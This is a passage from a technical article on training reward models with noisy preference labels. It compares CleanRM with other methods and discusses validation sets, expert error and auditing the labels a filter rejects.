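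The experimenters tested CleanRM on three datasets, with 5% of the training labels trusted and errors added to the rest. They made the chance of each error depend on the prediction of another reward model trained on clean labels. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true ratings that the reward model explained. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average rating. TrainRef, also from 2026, was the best earlier method that uses trusted labels.

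| Method | Uses trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | No | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Co-teaching | No | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Yes | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Gold loss correction | Yes | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

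CleanRM came first on all three datasets, but trusted labels did not guarantee a good result. Seven of the eight earlier methods that used them did worse on HelpSteer than SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues designed to work without any. On that dataset, the eight methods averaged 0.16 and the twelve without trusted labels averaged 0.17, although the paper states that methods with trusted labels generally did better. On the other two datasets, methods with trusted labels had an average advantage of only about 0.01.

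The likely reason is that the older methods use the labels too coarsely. Gold loss correction uses them to estimate one error rate for each class, and Meta-Weight-Net uses them to fit a single curve, but the errors in this test varied from answer to answer. Another experiment supports this explanation: giving CleanRM a single error rate for the whole dataset lowered its $R^2$ on HelpSteer from 0.34 to 0.10.

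The improvement also carried over to chatbots. The experimenters trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with reward models from several of the methods and measured its safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Its safety score was 0.67 with the unprotected reward model, 0.73 with SelectiveRM, 0.75 with TrainRef and 0.79 with CleanRM.

The simulated errors probably favoured CleanRM. They were based on a reward model's predictions, so another network could learn to predict them from the text. Errors made by tired or careless people may be harder to predict this way. With other base models, CleanRM's lead over TrainRef on PKU-SafeRLHF was smaller, at 0.01 to 0.02. Because $R^2$ is an average, it could also hide an entrenched mistake.

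### What a validation set can detect

The simplest way to use trusted labels is to keep them out of training and test the model on them. Shafayat and colleagues did this to decide when to stop majority-vote training. Developers can also use trusted labels in the test for entrenchment to compare versions of a model trained with and without the filter.

To detect a mistake on a rare type of pair, developers have to check accuracy on that type separately. If a validation set of 1,000 pairs includes ten of them, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% on those ten lowers the overall average by only 0.6 points, while chance alone could move it by about 2.5 points either way. The fall is much easier to notice among the ten, where correct rankings drop from eight to two. But if the type makes up only one pair in a thousand, a validation set of that size has a 37% chance of containing none.

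Choosing which pairs to check is therefore more efficient than sampling at random. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish two handwritten digits, one of which was 200 times as common as the other. With a balanced set of ten trusted images, the error rate was only about two points higher than with balanced training data. For preference data, developers could check pairs that the filtered and unfiltered models rank differently, since an entrenched mistake must be among them. If the models disagree on 2% of pairs, checking 200 of these gives as many useful examples as checking 10,000 pairs at random. The Skywork developers used a related method, collecting more labels for pairs similar to the human-verified ones that their reward model got wrong.

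Many experiments use noisy validation labels. CleanRM added errors to its validation set and used it to tune every method, but kept the test set clean. Uniform errors do little harm in validation, because they lower every model's score without changing their ranking. With 20% of labels flipped, a model that is 90% accurate scores 74%, and one that is 80% accurate scores 68%. But if the validation labels contain the same pattern of errors as the training labels, the model that has learned that pattern best will get the highest score.

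Cleaning the validation set with the model's own filter is worse. In the worked example, the stuck model agrees with only 20% of the labels for this comparison. If developers first run its filter over the validation labels, it removes every B label and the model's score rises to 100%.

### Experts who make the same mistake, and new behaviour

Trusted labels help less if the experts who provide them also miss errors. If experts miss the factual error in A half of the time, half of their labels favour A. The developers then need one trusted label for every five noisy ones to correct the model, three times as many as if the experts always caught the error. If the experts miss it at least 75% of the time, no number of their labels will be enough.

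Using AI models as checkers carries a similar risk. Liu and colleagues point out that co-teaching in effect adds a second label to each example, and ask whether another model would supply the third label that their theorem requires. They warn that labels from similar models are likely to depend on one another, in which case three of them provide less information than labels from three independent people. Experts who look up facts or run code have a source of information that the model and the original annotators lacked, and this matters more than how many experts there are.

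Trusted labels can also become outdated during online learning. A trusted set from the first week may contain no answers like those a chatbot gives in the tenth. If the reward model then makes a new mistake, the filter can entrench it while the score on the old validation set stays high. Developers could prevent this by checking some labels in every round. Expert demonstrations, such as those TREND uses, can also help because they bypass the filter, but they may not cover the new behaviour either.

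Developers also need to set aside some of the trusted labels for a final test. If the same labels are used to determine the weights or when to stop training, the model will tend to do well on them whether or not it has improved elsewhere.

### Auditing rejected labels

The most direct way to find false rejections is to take a random sample of the labels the filter dropped or flipped and ask experts to judge those pairs again. The experts should not see the original label or the model's prediction. The share of original labels they agree with estimates how often the filter's rejections were wrong.

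The share of rejected labels that are correct can look harmless even when a mistake has become entrenched. Suppose the comparison in the worked example makes up 1% of the data, and 5% of the other labels are wrong. If the filter rejects every wrong label elsewhere and every B label, about 14% of the labels it rejects are correct. A developer might be satisfied with a filter whose rejections are right 86% of the time. But in an audit of 200 rejected labels, about 28 would be correct, and in every one of those the labeler would have preferred a shorter answer to a long one with a factual error. A random sample of 200 pairs from the whole dataset would include only about two such comparisons.

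There is little published evidence from audits of this kind. For image data, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors that confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised. For preference data, the closest example is the Skywork project, where people agreed with only about 60% of the flips that older reward models made.

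An audit can also correct the model if developers return the confirmed labels to training as trusted ones. In the worked example, the filter rejects 80 of every 100 labels for the comparison, so auditing one in twelve rejected labels makes 6.7% of the comparison's labels trusted, the share needed to correct the model. Auditing a tenth of all rejected labels would mean rechecking about 0.6% of the dataset, compared with more than 6% if developers chose labels at random. But if the comparison has only ten noisy labels, an audit of one rejected label in ten has a 43% chance of missing all eight that could correct the model.
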